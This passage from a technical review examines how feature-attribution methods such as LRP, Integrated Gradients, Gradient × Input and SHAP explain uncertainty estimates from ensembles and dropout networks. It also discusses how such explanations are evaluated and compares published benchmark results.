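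An unsuitable choice of baseline can spoil either task and leave the other intact. Suppose Integrated Gradients is applied to $y_1=3a+b$ and $y_2=3a-b$ with the baseline $a=1$, $b=0$. Feature $a$ scores zero in both models because it has the same value in the baseline and the input. It therefore disappears from the explanation of the prediction, but the uncertainty scores are still (0, 1). With the baseline $a=0$, $b=1$, both models get the scores (3, 0), so the average is correct but the scores no longer show any disagreement. In a linear ensemble, an unsuitable baseline value for a feature does not harm the uncertainty scores as long as the models agree about that feature.

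Some faults affect both tasks but to different degrees. An explainer that halves a feature's score in every model halves the feature's contribution to the prediction, but cuts the variance of its score across models to a quarter. If it halves the scores of only some features, it will distort the uncertainty ranking more than the prediction ranking.

This cancellation doesn't occur when an explainer runs on a variance output, because there is only one network and one explanation. How well the explainer works then depends on whether it can handle the shape of the variance function, which may differ from the shape of the prediction. For example, Gradient × Input is exact for $y_1$ and $y_2$ but doubles the scores when applied directly to their variance (see the previous section).

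### A faithful explanation of a poor estimate

An explainer can only explain the estimate that the uncertainty estimator produces. If that estimate is poor, even a faithful attribution will mislead anyone who uses it to find the real sources of uncertainty.

Researchers dispute whether estimators can separate the two kinds of uncertainty. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) compared 19 methods on image classification. Twelve produce a distribution over predictions, and they split its entropy into an aleatoric and an epistemic part, as Watson and colleagues do for classifiers. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the rank correlation between the two parts was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve. They concluded that no existing method separated the two kinds in practice. That would limit any explainer. If one part always rises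 when the other does, their slopes are proportional, and Gradient × Input ranks the features identically for both.

Some correlation is unavoidable, because ambiguous images are rarer in ImageNet and so harder to learn. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (Toure and Stephens, 2026) reports a proof by De Jong and colleagues that valid estimators must correlate strongly where noise and difficulty of learning occur together, so a high correlation alone does not show that the estimators have failed. The gap between 0.45 and 0.78 suggests that this argument does not fully defend them. But the 0.45 comes from the models' own epistemic estimates, which are also in doubt.

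Data with known uncertainty avoid that circularity. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) kept the inputs of 13 real datasets but generated the outcomes from known distributions over functions, with known noise. They could then calculate the correct uncertainty for each case and compare it with the estimates of 17 methods. The average rank correlation with the correct values ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic and from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty.

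Their definition of epistemic uncertainty has two parts: the spread of the functions that remain plausible given the data, and the squared distance between the model's prediction and the average of those functions. Every method tracked the spread better than the total. An ensemble's variance can miss the distance entirely. If all five copies of the house-price model are too simple and undervalue large houses by the same $80,000, the variance of their predictions stays small because the shared error cancels. An error shared by all the explanations cancels in the covariance in the same way.

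Wizgall and colleagues found that the two kinds of uncertainty were less correlated than the 2024 results suggested. The correct aleatoric uncertainty and the correct spread had an average correlation of 0.42. The corresponding estimates had a correlation of 0.36 for deep ensembles and 0.50 for Monte Carlo dropout. For NGBoost-NIG, a tree-based method, the correlation was 1.00, so explanations of its two estimates could hardly differ. But Wizgall and colleagues tested regression on tabular data, while the 2024 benchmark tested image classification, so the difference in results may be partly due to the tasks.

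How a model is trained also matters. Toure and Stephens report a correlation of 0.985 between the epistemic estimate and aleatoric uncertainty for a pretrained model, compared with 0.312 for one trained from scratch. They conclude that the quality of the approximation behind the estimates matters at least as much as the choice of uncertainty measure. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) describes a design that trains the two estimates with separate parameters and separate targets. This design substantially reduced the correlation between the estimates on five benchmarks without harming the predictions.

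Deep ensembles, by construction, capture only part of epistemic uncertainty. According to *Frequentist Validity of Epistemic Uncertainty Estimators* (2025), they capture the part that comes from randomness in training, which seems to be the larger part in practice, but miss the part that comes from which data happened to be collected. The five house-price copies learned from the same sales, so neither their variance nor an attribution of that variance can show how much the estimate would change if the firm had recorded different sales.

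A poor uncertainty estimator can also distort a comparison between explainers. Suppose the real uncertainty in the two-model example comes from $a$, because both models learned the same doubtful weight of 3 from very little data. The faithful attribution of the ensemble's variance is still (0, 1). If explainers were tested against the real source of uncertainty, the faithful one would fail and the erratic one would pass, because its scores of (4, 1) happen to rank $a$ first.

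Some tests move a feature outside its usual range and check whether the feature's uncertainty score rises, which assumes that the estimator responds to the change. Wizgall and colleagues trained models on white wines and used the models' epistemic uncertainty estimates to pick out red ones. The best methods scored 0.979, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. When the researchers compared only red and white wines equally far from the training data, so that the reds stood out mainly by unusual combinations of features, the best score was 0.666. If an estimate hardly responds to such a change, a faithful explainer will show little effect from it.

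Feature flipping removes the highest-scoring features in turn and tracks the model's own uncertainty estimate, so it doesn't refer to the real source of uncertainty. Its results still depend on the estimator. On the wine-quality data, Schiller and colleagues found that LRP's score improved from 1.115 under Monte Carlo dropout to 0.898 under dropconnect (lower is better). LRP, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input scored within 0.01 of each other under either estimator. Dropout acted on all the linear layers and dropconnect only on the last, so the comparison doesn't isolate the type of estimator, but the change of estimator affected scores far more than the choice among these three explainers.

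### Do uncertain features count against the prediction?

If the two attributions were related in a simple way, an explainer that is good at one task would more plausibly be good at the other. Brown and Talbert (2022), in *Using Explainable AI to Measure Feature Contribution to Uncertainty*, applied common explainers to the epistemic uncertainty of neural networks. According to Schiller and colleagues, Brown and Talbert assumed that uncertain features count against the prediction, so one of their checks was the correlation between uncertainty and negative feature attributions.

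In one case the assumption is exactly right. Take a single network that chooses between two classes, and let $p$ be the probability of the class it favours and $z=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ the raw score behind that probability. The slope of the entropy $H$ with respect to feature $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial x_i}=-z\,p(1-p)\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial x_i}.$$

The multiplier $-z\,p(1-p)$ is negative and the same for every feature. Under Gradient × Input, a feature that counts against the favoured class therefore raises the entropy, and both tasks rank the features in the same order by size of score. Transfer is automatic here only because the entropy is a function of the prediction and so adds no information.

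Epistemic uncertainty depends on how much models disagree, which is separate from whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction. This is why Schiller and colleagues can use the very large house as a counterexample. Its floor area raises the predicted price and is also the main source of the uncertainty. An explainer that reported both facts correctly would do badly on Brown and Talbert's check.

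In the two-model ensemble, we can infer little about a feature's contribution to the uncertainty from the sign of its contribution to the prediction. Adding the same term, $cb$, to both models changes the average contribution of $b$ to the prediction to $c$, which can be any number, positive or negative. The variance is still $b^2$ and the correct uncertainty attribution is still (0, 1). For the same reason, the opposite hypothesis of Wang and colleagues, that features important to the prediction contribute more to its uncertainty, cannot be a general law. Either pattern may still be common in a particular kind of data.

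### Uncertainty that lies between outputs

A model that forecasts several quantities at once can have uncertainty that doesn't show in any single output. Koenen and colleagues demonstrated this with an artificial forecaster that has four independent inputs and four normally distributed outputs. Input $x_1$ affects only the average forecast, $x_2$ only the variances, $x_3$ both the variances and the correlations between outputs, and $x_4$ only the correlations. They computed Shapley values over all 16 subsets of inputs, so the results contain no error from sampling orderings of the inputs.

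When they explained the entropy of each output separately, $x_4$ scored exactly zero. When they explained the entropy of each output given the earlier ones, it had the largest negative score. The correlation between neighbouring outputs was about 0.92 in this case. For two normal outputs with correlation $\rho$, the joint entropy is

$$H(Y_1,Y_2)=H(Y_1)+H(Y_2)+\tfrac12\ln(1-\rho^2).$$

At $\rho=0.92$ the last term is about −0.94, a reduction that appears in neither output's own entropy.

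Such a correlation can be good or bad, depending on how the forecast is used. Suppose the outputs are electricity demand in two successive hours, each with a variance of 1. A correlation of 0.92 raises the variance of total demand from 2 to 3.84, so a planner who needs enough fuel for both hours faces more uncertainty, even though the joint entropy has fallen. An input that controls this correlation matters to the planner, but explanations of the separate hours assign it no importance.

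Scoring each output separately does not cause this problem for predictions, because the expected demand in each hour does not depend on the correlation between hours. The same explainer, used in the same way, can therefore explain every prediction correctly and still miss a source of uncertainty. A better Shapley method for separate outputs would not help. Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues (2026) prove in *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* that any attribution rule that keeps the standard Shapley axioms for a list of outputs must treat each output on its own. Koenen and colleagues avoid this restriction without giving up the axioms, because the joint entropy they explain is a single quantity.

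The covariance method has the same gap when Bley and colleagues extend it to several outputs. They explain the sum of the outputs' variances, which leaves out the covariances between them. In a forecast of 24 hourly values, a feature that affected only how those values vary together would not change that sum.

Such methods miss more for some models than for others, even when the models predict about equally well. Koenen and colleagues compared two forecasters of electricity use, DeepAR and Chronos, whose average errors were 0.127 and 0.13. Effects on the dependence between time steps made up a much larger share of the attributions for Chronos than for DeepAR. The exact share for Chronos is uncertain because two ways of estimating it gave substantially different values, but both values were well above DeepAR's.

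## By what measures is each kind of attribution judged?

Researchers rarely know the correct attribution for a real model, so they test explanations indirectly. Schiller and colleagues started from Co-12, a list of twelve desirable properties that Nauta and colleagues compiled from research on explaining predictions. They adapted measures of four of these properties to uncertainty and added a fifth property of their own. Feature flipping is the measure that other studies of uncertainty use most, and its meaning changes the most between explaining predictions and explaining uncertainty.

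### Feature flipping

Feature flipping removes the highest-scoring feature first, then the next, and records the explained quantity after each removal. If the explanation is faithful, the quantity should fall quickly. Let $q_0$ be its starting value and $q_k$ its value after $k$ of the $d$ features have gone. The area under the curve, scaled to start at 1, is

$$A=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}\frac{q_{k-1}+q_k}{2\,q_0},$$

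and lower is better. For predictions, $q$ is the predicted price or the probability of the predicted class. For uncertainty it is the ensemble's variance $s^2$.

In an invented example, the prediction for a house has a variance of 450, of which floor area contributes 300, location 100 and the building's age 50. If removing a feature takes away exactly its contribution, the area under the curve of remaining variance is 0.31 for a correct explanation and 0.69 for one with the order reversed. If removing floor area instead means setting it to zero, the copies of the model extrapolate in different directions, because no house in the training data had zero floor area. Floor area then contributes 750 instead of 300.

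| Order of removal | Start | After one | After two | After three | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, clean removal | 450 | 150 | 50 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Reversed, clean removal | 450 | 400 | 300 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Correct, floor area set to zero | 450 | 900 | 800 | 750 | 1.70 |
| Reversed, floor area set to zero | 450 | 400 | 300 | 750 | 0.96 |

The wrong explanation gets the better score when floor area is set to zero. The same replacement might do little harm to a test of price explanations, because it could still lower the average predicted price by far more than $30,000, the standard deviation for a variance of 900.

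Deleting features can make an input unfamiliar, and Schiller and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of tests that rely on deletion. Epistemic uncertainty is supposed to rise on unfamiliar inputs, so a good estimator of it makes the problem worse. Unfamiliar inputs can also distort tests of predictions, but there the distortion is a side effect.

For some kinds of uncertainty, even a clean removal should raise the uncertainty score. *Visualizing Uncertainty* (Jeong, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) maps which parts of an image contribute to "vacuity", a classifier's lack of evidence. With $K$ classes and evidence $e_k$ for each, vacuity is $K/(K+\sum_k e_k)$. A classifier with ten classes and 90 units of evidence has a vacuity of 0.1. Deleting a region that supplied 80 of those units raises vacuity to 0.5. It would be a mistake to score that rise as a failure.

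The choice of test cases matters too. A classifier's predicted class is by definition the one with the highest probability, so its curve starts high and can fall a long way. Uncertainty may start high or low. If two wines have variances of 1 and 3, and removing all their features leaves each with the average variance of 2, their scaled curves end at 2 and 0.67, which average 1.33. Testing only the more uncertain wine would show a fall to 0.67.

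The choice of test examples may help explain a large gap between two published results for the diagonal summary of CovLRP on wine quality with Monte Carlo dropout. Bley and colleagues tested the 100 examples with the highest uncertainty in each dataset and report 0.489. Schiller and colleagues picked their examples at random and report 1.115. The networks also differed, so the choice of examples may not account for the whole gap.

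### Better ways to remove a feature

Conditional resampling replaces a removed value with one that is plausible given the remaining features. Bley and colleagues estimate the distribution of the data by placing a small Gaussian bump on each known example, then draw the missing values from it. A house with ten rooms would get a floor area typical of ten-room houses instead of zero. Schiller and colleagues use the same approach for tabular data. For images, they blur the highest-scoring pixels, which removes detail but keeps the overall structure.

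Resampling works least well for uncertain inputs, where it is most needed. These inputs are often uncertain because the training data contain few like them, which also makes the estimated distribution poor there. Resampling can also understate the importance of correlated features. If the number of rooms almost determines the floor area, the resampled floor area will be close to the original, so the variance will hardly change even if floor area is important. Blurring is a limited test for a classifier trained only on sharp digits, because blurred digits are unlike its training data.

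Tests of prediction explainers also have these problems. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, ran a deletion test on more than 15 explainers with over 2,000 photographs and found that the ranking depended heavily on what replaced the removed pixels. They prove that the best method depends on the replacement even for a linear model. Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients are optimal when zeros replace the removed values, but the gradient alone is optimal when the test adds uniform noise. This is because setting a feature to zero changes the output by the feature's weight times its value, while adding noise changes the output by the weight times the noise, regardless of the feature's value.

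Every existing replacement they tested either left information in the image or pushed the image away from the training data. Filling the gap with a generative model did not solve this. They propose an artificial image that produces no activity in the network's second-to-last layer, which improves the trade-off between the two problems. But this image is tailored to one network. An ensemble would need an image that is neutral for every member, or a different image for each, and neither is obviously the neutral input for a variance.

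Insertion, which restores features to an empty image, gives more stable rankings than deletion. Picard and colleagues do not find this reassuring, because 80% of the insertion score accumulates while the image is still far from the training data. An ensemble's variance, a measure of uncertainty, is hardest to interpret on such inputs.

Another way to keep the altered inputs from being unfamiliar to the model is to retrain it after removing the features. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, reports that Hooker and colleagues did this for predictions and that several explainers performed close to random rankings. The method can evaluate an explainer only over a whole dataset, not on a single explanation. For uncertainty, retraining would also change what is being tested, because a retrained ensemble has its own variance.

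In *Identifying Drivers of Predictive Aleatoric Uncertainty*, Iversen and colleagues first compute the rank correlation between a model's variance estimates and its squared errors. Then they add noise to the three features with the highest uncertainty scores across the dataset, recompute the variance estimates, and correlate these with the original errors. If the explainer chose the right features, the correlation drops whether the variance estimates rise or fall, so the test doesn't have to assume either direction. The equivalent test for predictions measures how much the loss increases. The uncertainty test evaluates only one list of three features per dataset, not the explanations of individual cases.

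Flipping also favours one kind of explanation over another. In Bley and colleagues' tests on deep ensembles, the diagonal summary beat the marginal one, except for a small reversal for CovLRP on one dataset, even though the diagonal summary leaves out interactions between features. They suggest this happens because each removal moves the input further from the one being explained, and interactions are informative only close to it. A summary can therefore score better because it describes a wider region, even if it is less complete at the input being explained.

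### Repeatability, stability and complexity

Repeatability asks whether the same input gets the same explanation twice. It is the average similarity between an attribution $u$ and $M$ recomputed versions with different random seeds:

$$\mathrm{rep}=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathrm{sim}(u,u^{m}).$$

Gradient × Input gives identical attributions each time it explains the same prediction from a fixed network, because nothing in it is random. Monte Carlo dropout estimates uncertainty by randomly switching off different neurons on each run, so a measure of repeatability reflects the instability of the estimator as well as that of the explainer.

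Schiller and colleagues measure similarity by cosine, which compares the directions of two vectors, and by rank correlation. A high cosine is much too easy to get here because variances are never negative, so all diagonal attributions point in broadly similar directions. If 11 equal scores each changed by about 20% at random between runs, their cosine would still be about 0.96. SHAP got a similar cosine, 0.964, on wine quality, even though its rankings were essentially random from one run to the next.

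Relative input stability asks whether similar inputs get similar explanations. It takes the worst case over slightly altered inputs $x'$:

$$\mathrm{RIS}=\max_{x'}\frac{\left\|\dfrac{u(x')-u(x)}{u(x)}\right\|}{\max\left(\left\|\dfrac{x-x'}{x}\right\|,\ \varepsilon\right)} .$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero, and a lower score is better. For predictions, the measure includes only altered inputs that keep the same predicted class. Uncertainty has no classes, so Schiller and colleagues keep altered inputs whose variance changes by less than 0.05. The strictness of this condition depends on the scale of the data. The variance of a probability cannot exceed 0.25 and is usually far smaller, so the condition excludes almost nothing for a confident digit classifier.

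The numerator is a relative change, so a score that moves from 0.001 to 0.002 counts as much as one that moves from 100 to 200. Uncertainty scores are often tiny, and a few extreme cases caused the high averages on wine quality. Iversen and colleagues use a related measure, the local Lipschitz estimate, which divides the absolute change in the explanation by the absolute change in the input. This avoids dividing by small scores, but the result depends on units, so it can't be used to compare a price explanation in dollars with a variance explanation in squared dollars.

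Complexity is the entropy of the attribution. With $p_i=|u_i|/\sum_j|u_j|$,

$$C=-\sum_{i=1}^{d}p_i\ln p_i ,$$

which runs from 0, when one feature has all the credit, to $\ln d$, when all have equal shares. The house in the first section has price scores of 75 and 45 (thousand dollars), for a complexity of 0.66, and uncertainty scores of 400 and 50, for a complexity of 0.35. Both explanations are correct. The difference comes from the model, so a lower figure on uncertainty does not mean that the explainer did better there. An explainer that gave all the credit to a randomly chosen feature would get a perfect 0.

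### Agreement with a known truth

If researchers generate the data themselves, they know which features matter. Let $G$ be the set of those features and $R$ the attribution. Relevance rank accuracy is the share of $G$ that appears among the $|G|$ highest-scoring features, and relevance mass accuracy is the share of the total score that $G$ receives:

$$\mathrm{RRA}=\frac{|G\cap \mathrm{top}_{|G|}(R)|}{|G|},\qquad \mathrm{RMA}=\frac{\sum_{i\in G}|R_i|}{\sum_i|R_i|}.$$

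These measures carry over most directly from predictions to uncertainty. For predictions, $G$ contains the features that determine the mean, and for uncertainty, it contains those that determine the noise. Iversen and colleagues built an image dataset, MNIST+U, in which each image has a white digit that sets the target's mean and a grey digit that sets its standard deviation. $G$ is therefore the white digit's pixels for predictions and the grey digit's pixels for uncertainty.

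The scores should be compared with chance. In the synthetic table with 75 features, five of which drive the noise, a random ranking would have an expected rank accuracy of 0.07. In the red-wine data, where the researchers added five noise features to the original 11, it would be 0.31. As the previous section explained, a faithful explainer can also fail such a test if the model's uncertainty estimate is poor. Iversen and colleagues checked that their models' variance estimates were well calibrated and predicted the errors, which reduces this problem for the synthetic data.

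### Two measures made for uncertainty

Schiller and colleagues added a property called "conveyance", which is how reliably uncertainty reaches the scores of the features that should be responsible for it. They measure it in two ways.

Relative rank improvement makes one feature abnormal and checks whether it climbs the uncertainty ranking. For tables, the feature moves to four standard deviations above its mean. For images, a patch of pixels has its colours inverted. If the feature's rank goes from $r$ to $r'$, where 1 is the top, the measure is

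$$\mathrm{RRI}=\frac{r-r'}{r}.$$

The scale weights falls in rank much more heavily than rises. Among 11 features, a rise from last to first scores 0.91, but a fall from first to last scores −10. Schiller and colleagues perturb each feature in turn and average the scores. By the formula, the best possible average for 11 features is 0.73, and two unrelated random rankings would average −0.65. On wine quality, LRP, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input scored about 0.7, close to the maximum. SHAP scored about −0.5, from which Schiller and colleagues infer that the perturbed features moved down, but that score is slightly better than chance. The negative scores on handwritten digits are equally weak evidence of a fall in rank, because the chance level drops further as the number of ranked items grows.

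Uncertainty conveyance similarity compares the attribution with a calculation that should approximate it. Under Monte Carlo dropout, each hidden neuron with activation $a_j$ switches off with probability $p$, which gives its output a variance of $p(1-p)a_j^2$. If the explanation $e_i$ of feature $i$ responded linearly to these changes, its variance would be

$$u_{\mathrm{lin},i}=p(1-p)\sum_j\left(\frac{\partial e_i}{\partial a_j}\right)^2a_j^2 .$$

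The measure is the similarity between $u_{\mathrm{lin}}$ and the attribution obtained by actually running the network many times.

Both sides of this comparison use the same explainer, so an explainer scores well by agreeing with a linear approximation of its own behaviour. If an explainer always swapped the scores of floor area and location, the swap would appear in both vectors and the similarity would not change. A faithful explanation would score lower if the network responded to dropout in a strongly non-linear way, because the approximation would be poor.

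The approximation is sometimes exact. Schiller and colleagues applied dropconnect only to the last layer. In a regression network, the output is linear in that layer's weights, and so are the scores from Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients. The similarity for these two explainers should therefore be 1 apart from sampling error, whether or not their attributions are right. On wine quality, it was between 0.98 and 0.99. Schiller and colleagues suggest that restricting dropconnect to one layer may explain why it did better than dropout on this measure.

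### Checks on the measures

Researchers first questioned these measures as applied to explanations of predictions. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) tested the measures on one image classifier, using 10,000 small photographs, four explainers and an edge detector that ignores the network. They pointed out that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for a measure to be valid, and they could check reliability without knowing the correct explanations.

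Tomsett and colleagues checked whether each measure ranks the explainers in the same order on different images. They used Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for random ones, with 0.65 as a common minimum. The highest value for any version of any measure was 0.48. They also checked whether two measures agree. One is the drop in output when the most relevant pixels are removed first, and the other removes pixels one at a time and correlates the effects with the explainer's scores. The correlation between the two measures ranged from 0.00 to 0.34. When the researchers removed the *least* relevant pixels first, the order of the explainers reversed, and the edge detector was among the best. Because they tested a single model, they caution that their results show only that such measures can be unreliable, not that they always are.

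Schiller and colleagues ran similar checks on measures of uncertainty attributions. Agreement between methods is the rank correlation, across inputs, between two methods' scores. It is high if the inputs that are difficult for one method are also difficult for the others. Consistency of ranking is the correlation, across methods, between the scores on two inputs, and it is high if the methods come in the same order on every input.

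| Measure | Agreement between methods: wine | Digits | Consistency of ranking: wine | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature flipping | 0.821 | 0.036 | 0.845 | 0.261 |
| Repeatability (rank) | 0.168 | 0.647 | 0.762 | 0.527 |
| Relative input stability | 0.074 | 0.399 | 0.136 | 0.280 |
| Complexity | 0.279 | 0.656 | 0.766 | 0.553 |
| Relative rank improvement | 0.293 | 0.503 | 0.618 | 0.025 |
| Conveyance similarity (rank) | 0.064 | 0.410 | 0.862 | 0.847 |

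Flipping has the highest agreement of any measure on wine quality (0.821) and the lowest on digits. But SHAP's rankings on the wine data were close to random, and its flipping scores were still only slightly worse than the other methods'. The high agreement on wine could therefore mean that the score depends mostly on the wine and how features are removed, and hardly at all on the explanation.

The consistency of 0.845 should be discounted similarly. Schiller and colleagues define a method as an explainer combined with an uncertainty estimator, which gives ten methods on wine quality. Each of the five dropconnect methods had a better average flipping score than any of the five dropout methods. Suppose the dropconnect methods ranked first on every wine, but the order of explainers within each group was random. If the consistency check covered all ten methods together, the expected consistency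 would still be 0.76. Much of the apparent reliability may therefore come from ranking the estimators, whereas a test of transfer needs a reliable ranking of explainers.

The two measures of conveyance hardly correlate. On wine quality, their rank correlation ranged from −0.106 to 0.087. Schiller and colleagues argue that this is not a problem, because relative rank improvement tests prior beliefs about where uncertainty should come from, whereas conveyance similarity tests agreement with an approximation. The definitions support this argument, since an explainer that always swapped two features would keep the same conveyance similarity but score lower on relative rank improvement.

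However, the near-zero correlation is poor evidence for the reply. Rank improvement was almost at its maximum for LRP, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input, and conveyance similarity was too under dropconnect. Scores that barely vary between wines cannot correlate strongly, even if they measure the same thing. The scores for SHAP and LIME could vary more, but their rankings were mostly noise. The two measures do agree when compared across explainers instead of across wines, since both place the first three explainers above SHAP and LIME.

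Recent work on predictions has done more to repeat the warning that measures can disagree than to fix the cause. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no single measure is authoritative and that researchers should report where measures disagree. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* still lists three decisions that affect the result: the size of the removed regions, what replaces them and which class to track.

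A more constructive idea dates from 2022. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) defines a measure's "diagnosticity" as the probability that it prefers the more faithful of two explanations:

$$D(F)=P(u\succ_F v\mid u\succ v).$$

Here $u\succ v$ means that $u$ is more faithful than $v$, and $u\succ_F v$ means that the measure $F$ ranks $u$ higher. A coin toss would score 0.5. In the house example, flipping ranks the two explanations correctly when removal is clean and incorrectly when floor area becomes zero. The same measure can therefore be highly diagnostic for predictions but misleading for uncertainty.

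### Correlating two unreliable scores

Suppose a study grades each explainer on predictions and on uncertainty and correlates the grades. Random error in either grade weakens the correlation. If the errors are independent, the classical formula from psychological testing is

$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_P\,\rho_U},$$

where $\rho_P$ and $\rho_U$ are the reliabilities of the two grades. For a rough illustration, take 0.37 for predictions, which is the best value in Tomsett and colleagues' results without the edge detector, and 0.261 for uncertainty, the consistency of flipping on digits. Even if transfer were perfect, grades based on single images would then have a correlation of only about 0.31. A weak correlation at that level could not refute transfer.

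Averaging over many inputs removes most random error. By the standard formula for averaged scores, a consistency of 0.261 between single images gives a reliability of about 0.97 for an average over 100 images. The low figures in the table are therefore a serious objection to grading individual explanations, but a weaker one to ranking explainers over a whole dataset.

Averaging does not remove systematic error, which can raise or lower the correlation. If both tests set removed features to zero, both may give higher grades to explainers that also use zero as their reference point, and the grades would correlate even if neither reflected faithfulness. If removal raises uncertainty but lowers predictions, as in the house example, an explainer that is right on both tasks could rank first on one test and last on the other. A strong correlation would be good evidence of transfer only if it persisted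 when the two tests removed features in different ways, or if it also appeared in scores against a known truth.

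## Do rankings carry over when uncertainty is disagreement among models?

Bley and colleagues and Schiller and colleagues each graded several explainers on uncertainty that comes from disagreement among networks, but neither group graded the same explainers on predictions. Their results still give indirect evidence about whether rankings carry over. This is more plausible if the explainers that do best on uncertainty are already known to do better on predictions. But if the order of the explainers changes with the uncertainty estimator, no single ranking on predictions can match all the resulting rankings on uncertainty.

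### Seven regression datasets

Bley and colleagues used data on temperature forecasts, Californian house prices, French electricity prices, robot arm movements, bicycle hire in Seoul, wine quality and song release years. For each dataset, they trained one ensemble of ten networks, each with layers of 900, 600 and 300 neurons, and one network of the same size with dropout, which they sampled ten times. They then ran feature flipping on the 100 most uncertain test inputs.

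Alongside the covariance method, they tested five explainers in direct application. One was Shapley value sampling, the version of SHAP that averages over random orderings of the features. Another was sensitivity analysis, which scores a feature by the slope of the variance alone, without multiplying by the feature's value. The average flipping scores over the seven datasets were as follows (lower is better):

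| Method | Deep ensembles | Monte Carlo dropout |
|---|---|---|
| CovLRP, diagonal | 0.269 | 0.354 |
| CovLRP, marginal | 0.284 | 0.382 |
| LRP, direct | 0.288 | 0.398 |
| CovGI, diagonal | 0.291 | 0.371 |
| Shapley value sampling, direct | 0.303 | 0.438 |
| Integrated Gradients, direct | 0.333 | 0.422 |
| Gradient × Input, direct | 0.338 | 0.432 |
| CovGI, marginal | 0.343 | 0.434 |
| Sensitivity analysis, direct | 0.482 | 0.510 |

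### LRP's lead over Gradient × Input

On average, LRP beat Gradient × Input in direct application and under both summaries of the covariance method, whichever estimator supplied the uncertainty. In direct application, it won on all seven datasets with ensembles and on six of seven with dropout. If the two explainers were equally good, LRP would win all seven by chance about once in 128 tries. The size of its lead is less certain, because the temperature forecasts alone account for about 40% of the average gap in direct application with ensembles.

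Bley and colleagues attribute LRP's lead to its greater robustness. LRP-γ gives extra weight to positive contributions, which should keep small irregularities in a network from disturbing its explanation. That is an advantage in explaining a single network's prediction, so their reasoning assumes that it carries over to explaining uncertainty. But they measured neither robustness nor faithfulness on predictions. LRP explained uncertainty better in the benchmark, which doesn't show whether it also explained these networks' predictions better.

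The scores also suggest that LRP's lead over Gradient × Input came mostly from interactions between features. With ensembles, LRP led by 0.059 under the marginal summary but by only 0.022 under the diagonal one, which leaves out interactions. With dropout, the lead shrank from 0.052 to 0.017. Gradient × Input gained more than LRP from the switch to the diagonal, which is evidence against the explanation that its main problem was random errors that differed between networks. Such errors should have lowered its diagonal scores, because a variance counts them all as uncertainty.

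A likelier reason is that CovGI's interactions are informative only near the input, while LRP's may hold over a wider region and so remain useful after the test removes a few features. LRP's lead might be smaller in a test of predictions, because the average prediction contains no products of two networks' outputs.

### Changing the construction or the estimator

The choice between direct application and the covariance method can matter as much as the choice of explainer. With dropout, direct Gradient × Input scored 0.432. Switching to the diagonal summary of CovGI improved the score by 0.061, while applying LRP directly improved it by 0.034. With ensembles, the same two changes improved the score by 0.047 and 0.050, respectively.

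Although LRP is the better explainer of predictions, applying it directly to the variance does only about as well as the diagonal of CovGI with ensembles (0.288 against 0.291), and worse with dropout (0.398 against 0.371).

The estimator can also change the order of the explainers. In direct application, Shapley value sampling beat Gradient × Input on all seven datasets with ensembles but lost to it on six of them with dropout, using the same flipping procedure. A ranking on predictions could match both results only if the two explainers also swapped places on predictions when dropout replaced the ensemble.

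The reversal calls for some caution because Bley and colleagues trained one ensemble per dataset and give no margins of error, and five of the six losses were smaller than 0.02. The order of the five directly applied explainers was otherwise fairly stable. LRP came first and sensitivity analysis last under both estimators, and the rank correlation between the two orders was 0.7.

Sensitivity analysis may have come last because of how the test removes features. The researchers standardised the data, so zero is each feature's average, and resampling a removed feature tends to move its value towards that average. As in Picard and colleagues' proof about tests of predictions, this favours Gradient × Input over the slope alone. Sensitivity analysis would therefore probably do badly on predictions too, if that test removed features the same way. Its low scores on both tasks would then raise the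 correlation between the tasks, but only because both tests had the same bias.

Bley and colleagues also tested CovLRP on uncertainty they had created themselves. They trained five image networks to classify photographs of celebrities as male or female, leaving out every photograph with eyeglasses. They then fine-tuned a copy of the ensemble on the missing photographs and examined the 100 test images whose uncertainty fell most. CovLRP had attributed much of the original uncertainty on these images to the eyeglasses, and that share dropped after fine-tuning. A second experiment with hats gave the same result. These experiments support CovLRP without relying on feature removal, but they included no other explainer, so they can't show whether LRP was the best choice.

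### Wine and handwritten digits

Schiller and colleagues used smaller networks, with two hidden layers of 50 neurons for wine quality and a small convolutional network for the MNIST digits. They trained each network on five different splits of the data and explained 100 random test examples per split. For every attribution, they used the diagonal of the covariance method. They expected SHAP and LIME to fail, because random sampling breaks the method's assumptions, and included them to check whether the measures would detect the failure.

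In this table for wine quality, the first figure in each cell is for dropout and the second for dropconnect:

| Measure | LRP | Integrated Gradients | Gradient × Input | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature flipping (lower is better) | 1.115 / 0.898 | 1.119 / 0.891 | 1.124 / 0.897 | 1.219 / 0.941 | 1.209 / 0.947 |
| Repeatability, rank (higher) | 0.961 / 0.965 | 0.967 / 0.975 | 0.966 / 0.974 | 0.005 / 0.014 | 0.128 / 0.115 |
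| Relative input stability (lower) | 24.1 / 45.9 | 25.9 / 35.3 | 26.2 / 43.5 | 4.5 / 4.9 | 510.4 / 172.8 |
| Complexity (lower) | 1.722 / 1.689 | 1.704 / 1.624 | 1.695 / 1.567 | 2.378 / 2.375 | 2.356 / 2.357 |
| Relative rank improvement (higher) | 0.715 / 0.715 | 0.719 / 0.695 | 0.719 / 0.702 | −0.498 / −0.501 | −2.012 / −2.011 |
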